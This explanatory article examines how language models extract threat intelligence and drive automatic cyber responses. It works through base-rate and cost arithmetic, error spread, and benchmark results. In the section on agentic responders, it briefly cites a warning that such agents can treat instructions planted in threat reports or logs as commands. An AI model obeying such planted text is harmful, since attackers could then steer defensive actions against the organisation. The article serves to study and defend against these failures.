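# Machine-generated threat intelligence and automatic cyber response: the limits of checking and the risks of failure

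## How threat intelligence becomes an automatic response

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, in a form that defenders can act on. Security companies, government agencies and independent researchers publish much of it in ordinary prose, as blog posts or PDFs that describe a break-in, the malicious software used and the internet addresses it contacted. The readers work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. Software has long passed lists of bad addresses between organisations, but people still had to read the prose and decide what to do about alerts.

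Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, now do part of both jobs. If the organisation also lets software take defensive action based on the result, without a person approving each instance, the response is automatic. Much of the appeal comes from the cost and shortage of staff. Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, put labour at 80% of a security operations centre's budget and cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide.

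### From a report to an indicator

Suppose a security firm publishes a report one Tuesday about criminals who email fake delivery notices. Opening the attachment installs malicious software, which then contacts the domain parcel-update.example for instructions. A logistics company with 900 employees uses a model to read the firm's reports. This example is fictitious, and so are any timings below without a cited source, which indicate only an order of magnitude.

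A person or a program must first decide whether the report matters. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in Microsoft's threat-intelligence division sort incoming articles, search for further evidence on those they keep, and then draft their own report. Analysts on the team estimate that this takes several hours per incident. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sorted and scored 488 short incident descriptions in 708 seconds, about one and a half seconds each, and needed about eight minutes per incident to search for further evidence. The analysts' estimate covers the whole analysis, so the figures are not quite comparable, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

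The next stage is the indicator, a concrete trace tied to an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A hash identifies one file with almost no false alarms, but the attacker can get a new hash just by recompiling the program. Domains and addresses are harder to replace. The attacker's tools and habits change most slowly, so detection based on them stays useful longer, but it produces more false alarms because legitimate software can show the same traits.

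The American research organisation MITRE maintains a common catalogue of attackers' habits called ATT&CK, which SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes as a widely used knowledge base of tactics and techniques. Each technique has a number, so two reports that describe the same technique in different words can both cite it. T1556.004, for instance, stands for tampering with the way network devices check logins. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into two new ones, so labels assigned before then could be out of date.

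In the example, the model extracts three things from the text of the report: one domain, one technique (a malicious email attachment) and a note that the malware fetches its instructions from that domain. An analyst might need ten minutes to copy this out, and the model a few seconds. Analysts can also make mistakes, and Paine calls transcription errors a common problem during busy incidents.

A small program can confirm that the extracted domain occurs in the report. This check catches indicators the model invented, but not those it misread. Chen and colleagues show a model that mistook a commit ID, the label that programmers' version-control software gives to a saved change, for the hash of a malicious file. The string was genuine and looked exactly like a file hash. Their workflow therefore compares indicators with outside databases such as VirusTotal, and an expert reviews the draft.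 But a database can confirm only what somebody has already recorded, and the criminals in the example may have registered their domain too recently for it to be listed.

### From an indicator to a detection rule

The company now stores the domain in a format that other software can read, and may pass it to partners. A common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). OASIS, an industry standards body, approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). Software converts the domain to this format in well under a second, and a validator can check that the record is correctly formatted but not that its contents are true.

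The format of a record affects what happens when the record is wrong. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) requires an indicator to contain a pattern to look for and a date from which it is valid. An expiry date is optional, and an indicator without one does not expire. An optional score from 0 to 100 expresses the creator's confidence, which is otherwise unspecified. Only the creator can revoke a record, and revocation is permanent, but the standard does not prescribe what a receiving product should do with revoked data. Anyone else who republishes a record with changes must give it a new identifier, so the altered copy stays in force after the original is revoked, until its own creator revokes it too.

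A stored indicator has no effect until it becomes a detection rule, a machine-readable pattern that makes a security product raise an alert or block something. Many teams write their rules in Sigma, a vendor-neutral text format, and use a converter to translate each rule into the query language of their security product. An engineer could write the rule in the example in five minutes. It searches the log of domain lookups for parcel-update.example and treats any match as severe.

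Rules that detect behaviour take longer to write, because the engineer has to work out what the behaviour looks like in a log. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count that found matching Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns. The paper's system, AutoSigma, breaks a reported attack into steps, fills gaps using ATT&CK and the US National Vulnerability Database, and looks for the most similar rule in a public collection of more than 3,600. One model uses that rule as a template for a new one, which a second model critiques over repeated rounds until it passes.

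In the evaluation, "valid" mainly means that the rule converts into a working query. This is a weak test, because a rule that searched for every name ending in "update.example" would also convert, even though it would catch harmless sites along with the criminals'. The design also assumes that the incoming report is authentic and that the knowledge bases are correct. Running the new rule over last month's logs is a better test of whether it is safe to use. The computing takes minutes, but someone who knows the company has to review the hits and decide which were innocent.

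### From a rule to an isolated computer

On Wednesday an accounts clerk opens the attachment. Two kinds of software monitor the company's computers. An alert-collection system, or SIEM (security information and event management), gathers logs from the machines, puts them into a common form and compares them with the rules. An endpoint agent, or EDR (endpoint detection and response), runs on each computer, records its activity and can intervene there. When the clerk's laptop looks up parcel-update.example, the lookup matches the rule, and within seconds an alert appears with the machine, the user and the time.

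In a centre that works by hand, the alert joins a queue. According to Habibzadeh and colleagues, junior analysts usually decide whether an alert is real and urgent, more experienced analysts investigate the serious ones, and the most senior handle major incidents and look for intruders that no alert has revealed. It would not be unusual for an analyst to reach the laptop's alert after forty minutes and spend another fifteen on it, with the malware running all that time.

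The alternative is a response playbook, a fixed list of steps that runs on a platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). If the alert is severe and the machine is not on a list of exceptions, the company's playbook sends the endpoint agent a command to isolate the machine, then opens a ticket. To isolate the machine, the agent blocks every network connection except its own connection to the security team. The laptop is disconnected less than a minute after the alert arrives. An analyst could check the decision before or after the isolation, or not at all.

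The company could also block the domain for all 900 employees at once through its central name resolver, the server that translates domain names into addresses, though a mistaken block would affect all of them too. Paine favours this kind of broad, automatic deployment because one indicator can protect thousands of people, but adds that defenders should weigh their confidence in each source before deploying its indicators automatically.

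### Fixed playbooks and models that choose the next step

A playbook responds to the same conditions in the same way every time. The people who write it can list every branch, try each one on a test machine and know in advance what the software is able to do. But it can respond badly to situations that nobody foresaw. For example, it will isolate a laptop whose user is in the middle of stopping a far worse attack, because no branch checks for that.

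In newer systems, a model chooses the steps. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older agents, which followed predefined rules and adapted poorly, with agents built on language models, which plan, call tools and act on what they find. After the same alert, such an agent might search the logs for other machines that contacted the domain and find two. It might then read the clerk's recent logins, notice one from an unfamiliar country, disable the account and isolate all three computers. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and slightly different evidence could have produced another.

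A model that chooses each step based on its earlier findings works more like a good analyst than a playbook does, but it is much harder to test. An early misreading can affect the whole investigation, and Xu and colleagues warn that long chains of tool use can amplify small compromises into failures of the entire run. They also warn that a model can treat untrusted content as instructions, a weakness that playbooks hardly have. Strangers write threat reports and much of the text that appears in logs. Many designs could fall between playbooks and a model that acts freely. For example, a model could investigate freely but act only by choosing from a short menu of playbooks.

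### How to count mistakes

The same few measures apply at every step, from extracting domains to judging alerts. Suppose the company's model processes a batch of reports that mention 200 domains and flags those it classifies as malicious.

| | Truly malicious | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the domain | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

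The 15 harmless domains that the model flagged are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged domains that are malicious, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of malicious domains that the model flagged, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless domains that the model flagged, here 15 of 150, or 10%. A vendor can therefore correctly quote "10% false positives" even though a customer finds that a quarter of the blocks are wrong.

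Calibration is how closely the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If it gave each of the 60 flagged domains a confidence of 90%, it was overconfident, since only 75% were malicious. This matters when a playbook contains a rule such as "isolate if confidence exceeds 85", because a badly calibrated score makes the rule wrong more or less often than its author expected.

All of these figures depend on ground truth, the reference answers used to score the output. Experts usually supply it, or the testers stage an attack themselves and so know what happened. Chen and colleagues found indicators easy to label, but assigning ATT&CK techniques took expert judgement. Experts also miss things. When AutoSigma produced rules that were not in the reference set, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues counted them as new discoveries, but a stricter scorer might have counted some as errors.

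### Who approves the action

Organisations can arrange approval in three ways, and many will mix them.

- Approval first. The software prepares the isolation and waits until a person confirms it. No wrong isolation happens unless that person also gets it wrong, but the attacker keeps working while the request sits in the queue.
- Veto or reversal. The software announces the isolation and goes ahead after, say, five minutes unless somebody objects, or it acts at once and a person can undo it. Reconnecting a laptop is easy. Restoring a deleted file may not be, and nobody can give back a morning of missed deliveries.
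- Limits. The software acts alone inside boundaries that people set beforehand: laptops but never servers, no more than five machines an hour, automatic release after four hours. Anything beyond them goes to a person.

Under approval first, a person approves each response, so only veto and limits produce automatic responses in the sense used here. Under both, much depends on intervention time, the time from the first wrong automatic action until someone or something stops it. Well-chosen limits cap the damage in the meantime.

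It also matters which step the person approved. An engineer may have reviewed only the rule and found it sound. If so, that one approval covers every isolation the rule later triggers, and nobody reviews them individually.

### Wrong intelligence and wrong targets

A harmless machine can lose its connection for two quite different reasons.

The intelligence may be wrong. Suppose the report also mentions the website of the real delivery firm whose notices the criminals imitate, and the model extracts that domain as malicious. At a logistics company, half the staff may visit that site in a morning. Rereading the report or checking most reputation databases would expose the mistake. Stale indicators are another example. They were correct when published but no longer are, which is why Paine wants defenders to remove indicators at the end of their useful life.

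A response can also hit the wrong target when the intelligence is right. Paine gives several ways this can happen. Attackers may have hijacked a legitimate web server that still serves its ordinary visitors, so its address is both malicious and in normal use. Cloud providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. The hash of a common remote-administration tool may correctly indicate a given attack and also match the program the company's own support staff use every day.

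A similar failure can happen in the example if the rule reads the wrong log. Laptops rarely look up domains on the open internet themselves. They ask the company's name resolver to do it, so the resolver can appear to be the machine that contacted parcel-update.example. The domain is malicious, the report is accurate and the rule is valid, but the playbook isolates the resolver, and most of the 900 employees can barely reach a website without it. Checking the report or the domain could not have caught this error; that requires a person who knows what the machine is for, or a record that shows it.

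## Base rates, delay and spread in automatic response

The playbook wrongly isolated one machine, the name resolver. Whether a company should accept the risk of such errors depends on how many of its alarms are real, how much harm a wrong action does compared with a delay, and how far an error spreads before somebody stops it. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are often guesses. Every figure below without a named source is illustrative.

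### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 alerts, of which 100 come from real attacks. It catches all 100 but also flags 8% of the harmless alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured on 50 harmless alerts. In this example, the model flags 792 of the 9,900 harmless alerts, so only 100 of its 892 alarms are correct, a precision of about 11%.

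The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious, which here is 1%. The 8% false-alarm rate came from a test in which half the alerts were attacks. In that test, the model raised 50 correct alarms and 4 false ones, a precision of 93%. If a company relied on that precision and let the model isolate machines at a base rate of 1%, about eight in nine isolations would be wrong.

The table gives the precision of a model that catches every attack, at several base rates and false positive rates.

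| Real attacks per 10,000 alerts | 8% of harmless alerts flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate must be about as low as the base rate for even half the alarms to be right.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is malicious. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Missing some attacks matters much less. If a detector finds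 only 70% of them but keeps its false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than by how well they recognise attacks. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than he required, though the best of those that look for known attack patterns came close to the required rate.

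Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and it depends on what one counts. He counted log records. The model in the example sees only alerts, which detection rules have already picked out of the logs, so a base rate of 1% is not absurdly high. Each filter raises the base rate for the next one. If a second test had the same 8% error rate, and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would pass the 100 real alarms and only about 63 of the 792 false ones, raising precision to 61%.

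Filtering has not solved the problem, however. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy persists and that there is still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate means.

A model with 11% precision can still be very useful for sorting alerts. It clears 9,108 harmless ones, which would take analysts almost 2,300 hours to review at fifteen minutes each. The danger in sorting is missed attacks. If the model missed four of the 100, they would sit among more than 9,000 cleared alerts that nobody reads. False alarms matter most when they trigger an automatic response. Axelsson expected people to stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false, though he had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. A playbook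 would carry out all 792 wrong isolations, because it acts on every alarm regardless of how many are false.

### When to act before checking

Whether to act on low-precision alerts also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack. Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, start from the premise that a false alarm does significantly less harm, in which case a defender should tolerate many of them. That is reasonable if each false alarm takes fifteen minutes of an analyst's time, but less clearly so if each one causes a machine to be taken off the network.

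Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm a wrong action does until someone reverses it, and D the damage a real attacker does while the defender waits for a check. Assume for now that the check is always right.

If the company acts first, it loses nothing when the threat is real and H when it is not, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. If it waits, it loses D when the threat is real and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is p × D. Acting first is better when

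(1 − p) × H < p × D, which rearranges to p > H / (H + D).

Suppose D is 40,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs 10,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. If wrongly isolating the server that takes customers' orders costs 200,000, the threshold is 200,000 / 240,000, or 0.83. Evidence that justifies isolating the laptop may therefore be too weak to justify isolating the server.

The 892 alarms from the first calculation, where p is 0.11, justify neither. Isolating a laptop for each alarm would cost 7.9 million (792 false alarms at 10,000 each), while waiting would cost 4 million (100 true alarms at 40,000 each). Isolating first would break even only if a wrong isolation cost about 5,050.

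Ulvila and Gaffney published an equivalent rule in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003). They define C as the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is better when p exceeds 1 / (1 + C), which is the formula above with C equal to D / H. Their main example sets C at 500, so responding is better when the probability of an intrusion is above about 0.2%. They apply the rule to a 1998 test with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. By their figures, about a quarter of the detector's alarms would be real, yet the best policy is to respond to every alarm. If more than about 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, the best policy would be to treat every session as an intrusion, even if it raised no alarm.

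Unlike Axelsson, Ulvila and Gaffney reject any fixed target for false alarms and want to judge detectors by expected cost. For automatic response they are right, since the same false alarm can be trivial on one machine and ruinous on another. But a ratio of 500 compares responding with never responding. If someone will check the alarm within the hour, only the damage done in that hour belongs in D, so the ratio is much smaller and the threshold much higher. Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge that their analysis handles delayed detection and response only implicitly.

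A faster check does not necessarily favour waiting, because it also shortens wrong isolations. If an attacker does 1,000 of damage a minute and a wrong isolation costs 250 a minute, a forty-minute check gives a D of 40,000 and an H of 10,000. A four-minute check reduces these to 4,000 and 1,000. The threshold is 0.2 in both cases, though the possible losses are a tenth as large with the faster check. Real costs are unlikely to grow so evenly. An attacker might do little for half an hour and then reach the file server, in which case a four-minute check is well worth waiting for.

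#### Estimating the costs

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues score these costs in points rather than money. They give a firewall or name server 5 points for importance and a Windows workstation 1, then multiply by a score for the type of attack, which is 30 for an attack that puts a service out of action. They suggest that cutting off a legitimate user can count as such an attack on the machine concerned, so wrongly isolating the logistics company's resolver scores 150 and wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop scores 30. Their rule is to respond only if the possible damage is at least as great as the cost of the response, so a simple network probe (damage 2, response 5) is only logged. Unlike the threshold, this rule does not account for how likely the alarm is to be right.

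Lee and colleagues also warn that trying to quantify every cost usually produces misleading results. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system for responding to intrusions and recovering from them, uses ratings such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that defenders lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. Rough estimates are sometimes good enough for comparing p with the threshold. If the harm of isolating the laptop is between 5,000 and 20,000, the threshold is between 0.11 and 0.33, so a defender needs a better estimate if p is 0.2 but not if it is 0.9.

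#### When the confidence score is wrong

A playbook acts on the model's confidence score instead of p, so an overconfident model can trigger a response when p is below the threshold. Suppose the model is as overconfident about alerts on the order server as it was about the 60 flagged domains, and reports 90% confidence where 75% of alerts prove correct. The score is above the 0.83 threshold, so the playbook isolates the server, at an expected cost of 25% of 200,000, or 50,000. The expected cost of waiting would have been 75% of 40,000, or 30,000. The same overconfidence does no harm on a laptop, because both 90% and 75% are far above the 0.2 threshold.

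A change in base rate can cause a much larger error. If engineers calibrated the score on alerts of which half were attacks, it could be 93% for alarms that are right 11% of the time in the company's own traffic. The playbook would then isolate both laptops and servers without enough evidence to justify either. Engineers have to calibrate the score on the company's own alerts, or at least correct for how rare attacks are among them.

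#### Imperfect checks and permanent actions

Suppose the check misses 10% of real threats and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless alerts. If the action is reversible and the company follows the result of the check either way, the threshold stays the same. When the check misses an attacker, the machine ends up connected whether or not the company isolated it before the check. When the check wrongly confirms a threat, the machine ends up isolated in both cases. The errors therefore add the same loss to both policies.

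They matter more when the action is permanent, because a later check cannot undo it. H is then the whole lasting loss. Suppose that wrongly wiping a server costs 200,000, that an attack the company never stops costs 400,000, and that D is still 40,000. With a perfect check, the company should wipe the server at once only if p exceeds 0.83. With the imperfect check, waiting has an expected cost of 20,000 if the threat is harmless and 80,000 if it is real, because the company then suffers the delay and a 10% chance of missing the attack. The threshold for wiping at once falls to 0.69, since a poor check is less worth waiting for. If p is below about 0.06, the check's false confirmations would do more harm than leaving the server alone.

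Doctors also have to choose between acting immediately and checking first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. A security team can usually isolate the server while it checks, which makes permanent action less tempting.

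#### Evidence that arrives over time

So far the defender has made a single decision, but logs keep arriving while the defender waits. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) model a defender who updates the probability of an intrusion at each time step and can take a limited number of defensive actions in a fixed order. They prove that the best policy is a set of thresholds on that probability. The last action blocks all outside access, which stops both the attacker and the service. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), the defender starts with the least disruptive action, which fits the formula above because a less disruptive action requires less certainty.

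*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) proposes using the thresholds to decide when to run an automatic action or when to alert a person. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports that the original method beat competing ones on a replica of a network with 31 servers. In the original model, however, the attacker starts at a random moment and then follows a fixed script. A real attacker who knows the threshold could try to stay just below it, and modelling attackers who adapt required different mathematics in the 2023 paper.

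Waiting after an alarm can also be a deliberate policy, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait when attackers are rare among users. The optimal rule is hard to implement, but in simulations a simpler, short-sighted version did better than several policies in common use.

### How far an error spreads

The formula treats each action separately, but one faulty rule can act on thousands of machines. Suppose a security vendor's 50,000 customer machines download updates at an even rate over an hour. The vendor publishes a rule that classifies a harmless program as malicious and isolates any machine that runs it. About 833 machines receive the rule each minute. If every machine runs the program and the intervention time is 40 minutes, the rule isolates about 33,000 machines before someone stops it.

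Even if the vendor intervenes within ten minutes, more than 8,000 machines may already be offline. Staged release works better than faster intervention. The vendor sends a change to a small share of machines first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. A first stage of 1% limits the harm to 500 machines, however long the vendor takes to notice the problem, provided it does not widen the release in the meantime. Without stages, the vendor would have to stop the rule within 36 seconds to keep the harm to 500 machines.

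Stopping a rule does not repair the machines that already have it. If each machine takes someone fifteen minutes to repair, 33,000 machines take more than 8,000 hours and 500 take 125. Faulty security updates have spread through real fleets. The even rate used here is a simplification, because in real fleets some machines are switched off and others update at once.

Spread also changes the threshold for acting first. If each wrong isolation costs 300, the harm from the unstaged rule is about 10 million. With D at 40,000, the vendor would need to be more than 99.6% sure of the rule. A first stage of 500 machines reduces the harm to 150,000 and the threshold to about 79%. This comparison is fair only if the attack threatens a few machines. If it is spreading across the whole fleet, D grows too, and the other 49,500 machines stay unprotected while the vendor watches the first stage.

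A small first stage can also miss the fault. If the rule breaks only name resolvers and the fleet has five of them, a random 1% of machines would include none of the five about 95% of the time. The vendor would then see no problem and send the rule to everyone. The vendor would do better to include at least one machine of each important kind in the first stage. Even then, it must watch for the right symptom, because a resolver can keep reporting that it is healthy while no one can reach a website.

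### Chains and shared sources

Several steps can go wrong before a rule isolates a machine. If a model has to extract an indicator, write a rule and pick a machine, and it gets each step right 90% of the time with independent errors, it gets all three right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time. With ten such steps, it would get them all right only about 35% of the time. To get all three steps right 95% of the time, it would have to get each one right about 98.3% of the time.

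Assuming that the steps in a chain fail independently is fairly pessimistic. If the same confusing reports caused the errors at every step, the whole chain could be right as often as 90% of the time. If the errors always fell on different reports, it would be right 70% of the time. These limits hold only if each step is right 90% of the time over all cases. Engineers who test a step by giving it correct input may measure 90% accuracy, but the step may be much less accurate when the previous one has failed. Jajodia and colleagues found this kind of failure in models that investigate incidents. Models that could not extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic could not answer later questions about the PDF either.

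Some chains are more reliable than multiplying the success rates of their steps suggests, because a later step can catch an earlier mistake. For example, a detection rule that matches half the company's computers on its first test is probably wrong, whatever the threat report contained. This helps only if the pipeline checks for such signs and stops when it finds one.

Assuming that checks fail independently is usually too optimistic. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. But suppose that, of 1,000 errors, each check misses 100, including the same 50 because of one wrong entry in a database that both consult. About three more get past both by coincidence, for a total of 5.3%, about five times the share expected under independence. If the two checks always miss the same errors, the second catches no more errors and the figure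 stays at 10%.

Ulvila and Gaffney calculate how much a second, independent detector would lower the expected cost of intrusion detection. On the 1998 traffic, one detector that misses 28% of intrusions has an expected cost of 0.009 per session, where 1 is the cost of a false alarm. Adding a second with the same performance brings this below 0.003 if the defender responds when either raises an alarm. A clearly worse second detector still brings it down to about 0.005. Two copies of one detector reading the same traffic would not lower the expected cost. Ulvila and Gaffney say that two detectors with identical performance could be independent if they used completely different methods.

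The second test, which raised precision from 11% to 61%, depended on the same assumption. If the second model also wrongly flagged half of the 792 harmless alerts that the first had flagged, 396 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 20%. That could easily happen if both models read the same misleading log entry or were trained on much of the same text.

A playbook may block a domain only if three threat feeds list it. If each feed wrongly lists 10% of harmless domains, independently of the others, all three wrongly list the same 0.1% of harmless domains. If two of the feeds copy the third, the figure is 10%. Copies can be hard to recognise, because an altered STIX record carries a new identifier. If an analyst traces all three entries to one blog post, the analyst has only one piece of evidence against the domain.

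A company can measure how often two checks miss the same mistakes by planting known mistakes in a batch of reports, running both checks and counting the mistakes that get past both. Their separate error rates do not show this. The planted mistakes have to include errors in the sources that the checks rely on; otherwise the test leaves out the failures that the checks share.

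## Tests of models that write threat intelligence

Most of the error rates in the calculations above were invented. Researchers have measured models' actual error rates by giving them threat reports that experts had labelled and comparing their answers with the labels.

### Finding the facts in a full report

Early tests used very short texts, which made the task look easier than it is. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) lists four earlier studies with average inputs of 18 to 106 words, in which precision reached 0.89. A real report runs to thousands of words, and much of it can be about something other than its main subject. For example, a report on one group's campaign may also describe other groups that used the same method, or the same group's attacks in earlier years.

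Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 full reports about campaigns that 86 groups launched between 2008 and 2020. These were leading models in 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. Each model had to identify the group, the campaign's start date, the method of attack and the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited. Vulnerabilities are software flaws, and known ones have public CVE numbers. The table gives the range of results across the three models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

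| What the model had to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| The campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Method of attack | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

For every 100 vulnerabilities that the attackers had exploited, the models correctly listed 87 to 90 and wrongly listed roughly 35 to 43 others. Mezzi and colleagues attribute the wrong entries to unrelated material in the reports. If they are right, many of these entries are real vulnerabilities that a report mentions in passing. A program that checks only whether each CVE number appears in the text would accept all of those.

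The harm from errors in the list depends on how the company uses it. If the company uses the list to decide what to patch first, a wrong entry wastes some staff time and a missing one may leave a vulnerability unpatched. The same precision would be much worse in a list of domains to block, because about three blocks in ten would be wrong.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised precision on vulnerabilities to between 0.74 and 0.79, but made all three models worse at naming the group. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled examples, lowered most scores, though it raised Gemini's precision on methods of attack from 0.68 to 0.89. The fine-tuning results need some caution because the main scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral are identical to two decimals for all four kinds of fact, which is unlikely for two different models.

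All the reports were old enough that the models could have seen them in training, which may have raised the scores. But when the researchers gave the models only a group's name and description and asked which vulnerabilities it had exploited, recall was between 0.06 and 0.17, so memory alone was little help. A security team that asks a chatbot this question without giving it a report should not use the answer to decide what to patch.

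### Confidence scores and repeated runs

Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups answers by confidence and finds each group's gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives another 40 answers a confidence of 50%, and 24 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 10 points. The calibration error weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

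The researchers could test only GPT-4o in this way. Its error was 0.16 on groups and 0.28 on vulnerabilities. Adding examples to the prompt raised the error on vulnerabilities to 0.35, even though it made the answers more accurate. The error of 0.28 is more likely to come from too much confidence than too little, although the measure ignores the direction of each gap. GPT-4o's precision on vulnerabilities was 0.67, and a model that was right 67% of the time would have an error of 0.28 if it gave every answer a confidence of 95%.

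Mezzi and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.32 on vulnerabilities, which is worse than that baseline, so a playbook would have worked better without using the model's confidence.

These figures apply to confidence scores that the researchers calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. This method tends to make longer answers look less certain. A company might instead prompt the model to write its own confidence score, which could be better or worse calibrated.

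Mezzi and colleagues also claim that the models are inconsistent. They ran each extraction ten times on the same input, with settings that minimise randomness, and computed intervals for the average scores. Almost all of these intervals were at most 0.02 wide. The fine-tuned Gemini's precision on campaigns, for example, lay between 0.58 and 0.60. An interval for an average is usually narrower than the spread of the single runs, but intervals this narrow are still weak evidence of inconsistency. The scores varied more when the models answered from memory, where the widest interval was 0.06.

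But a model can get the same score on every run while giving different answers. Suppose that attackers have exploited 100 vulnerabilities. The model finds 90 of them on Monday and 90 on Tuesday, but misses a different ten each day. Recall is 0.90 both times, yet 20 of the vulnerabilities appear on only one of the two lists. A company that relied on one of these lists would patch different vulnerabilities depending on the day it ran the model. Mezzi and colleagues treat an interval of zero width as perfect consistency, but this model would have such an interval. To measure consistency, they would have had to compare the lists entry by entry and count the changes. The paper may well be right that the models are inconsistent at extraction, but it does not show this.

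### From sorting articles to copying indicators

The test by Chen and colleagues was closer to analysts' daily work, because its articles and labels came from Microsoft's own threat-intelligence analysts. The first task was to decide which of 488 articles deserved further analysis. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36. These rates imply that 99 articles were worth keeping and that GPT-4o kept 98 of them, along with 175 that the analysts had rejected. Given the full articles, it kept all 99 but also 227 that the analysts had rejected. o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, had somewhat higher precision (0.40) when working from descriptions, but missed nine of the 99.

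As with alerts, a model with low precision can still be useful for sorting. GPT-4o discarded 215 articles and missed one that mattered. But the 175 unwanted articles it kept go on to the next stage. Searching for further evidence on them, at about eight minutes each, takes more than 23 hours of processing, and then someone has to read the drafts. If nobody reads the drafts, indicators from those articles can become detection rules, because an article can contain many domain names without describing an attack.

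A later stage would therefore have to remove the unwanted articles that the first let through, and the extraction results suggest that it would often fail. On 1,310 labelled indicators, GPT-4o's precision was 0.82 and o3-mini's was 0.85. If a playbook blocked everything that GPT-4o extracted, more than one block in six would be wrong, even without unwanted articles. Chen and colleagues do not report recall for this task, so their results do not show how many indicators the models missed.

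When GPT-4o searched for further evidence, it found an average of 3.5 web pages per incident that another model judged to contain additional information. The judge was instructed to check whether the information was new, not whether it was true, so a page with an invented detail would count as a success.

Microsoft's analysts use a tool that adds database checks and expert feedback to the model's work. Chen and colleagues write that it raised the precision of indicator extraction by 26 percentage points. Their detailed results show rises of only 2 to 5 points, including 2.6 for GPT-4o, so the figure of 26 may be the result of a misplaced decimal point. With GPT-4o, the tool also took almost four times as long. The databases had little information on some new attacks. In a sample report about an attack on Ivanti's remote-access products, the tool listed four file hashes, but VirusTotal had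 a record of only one.

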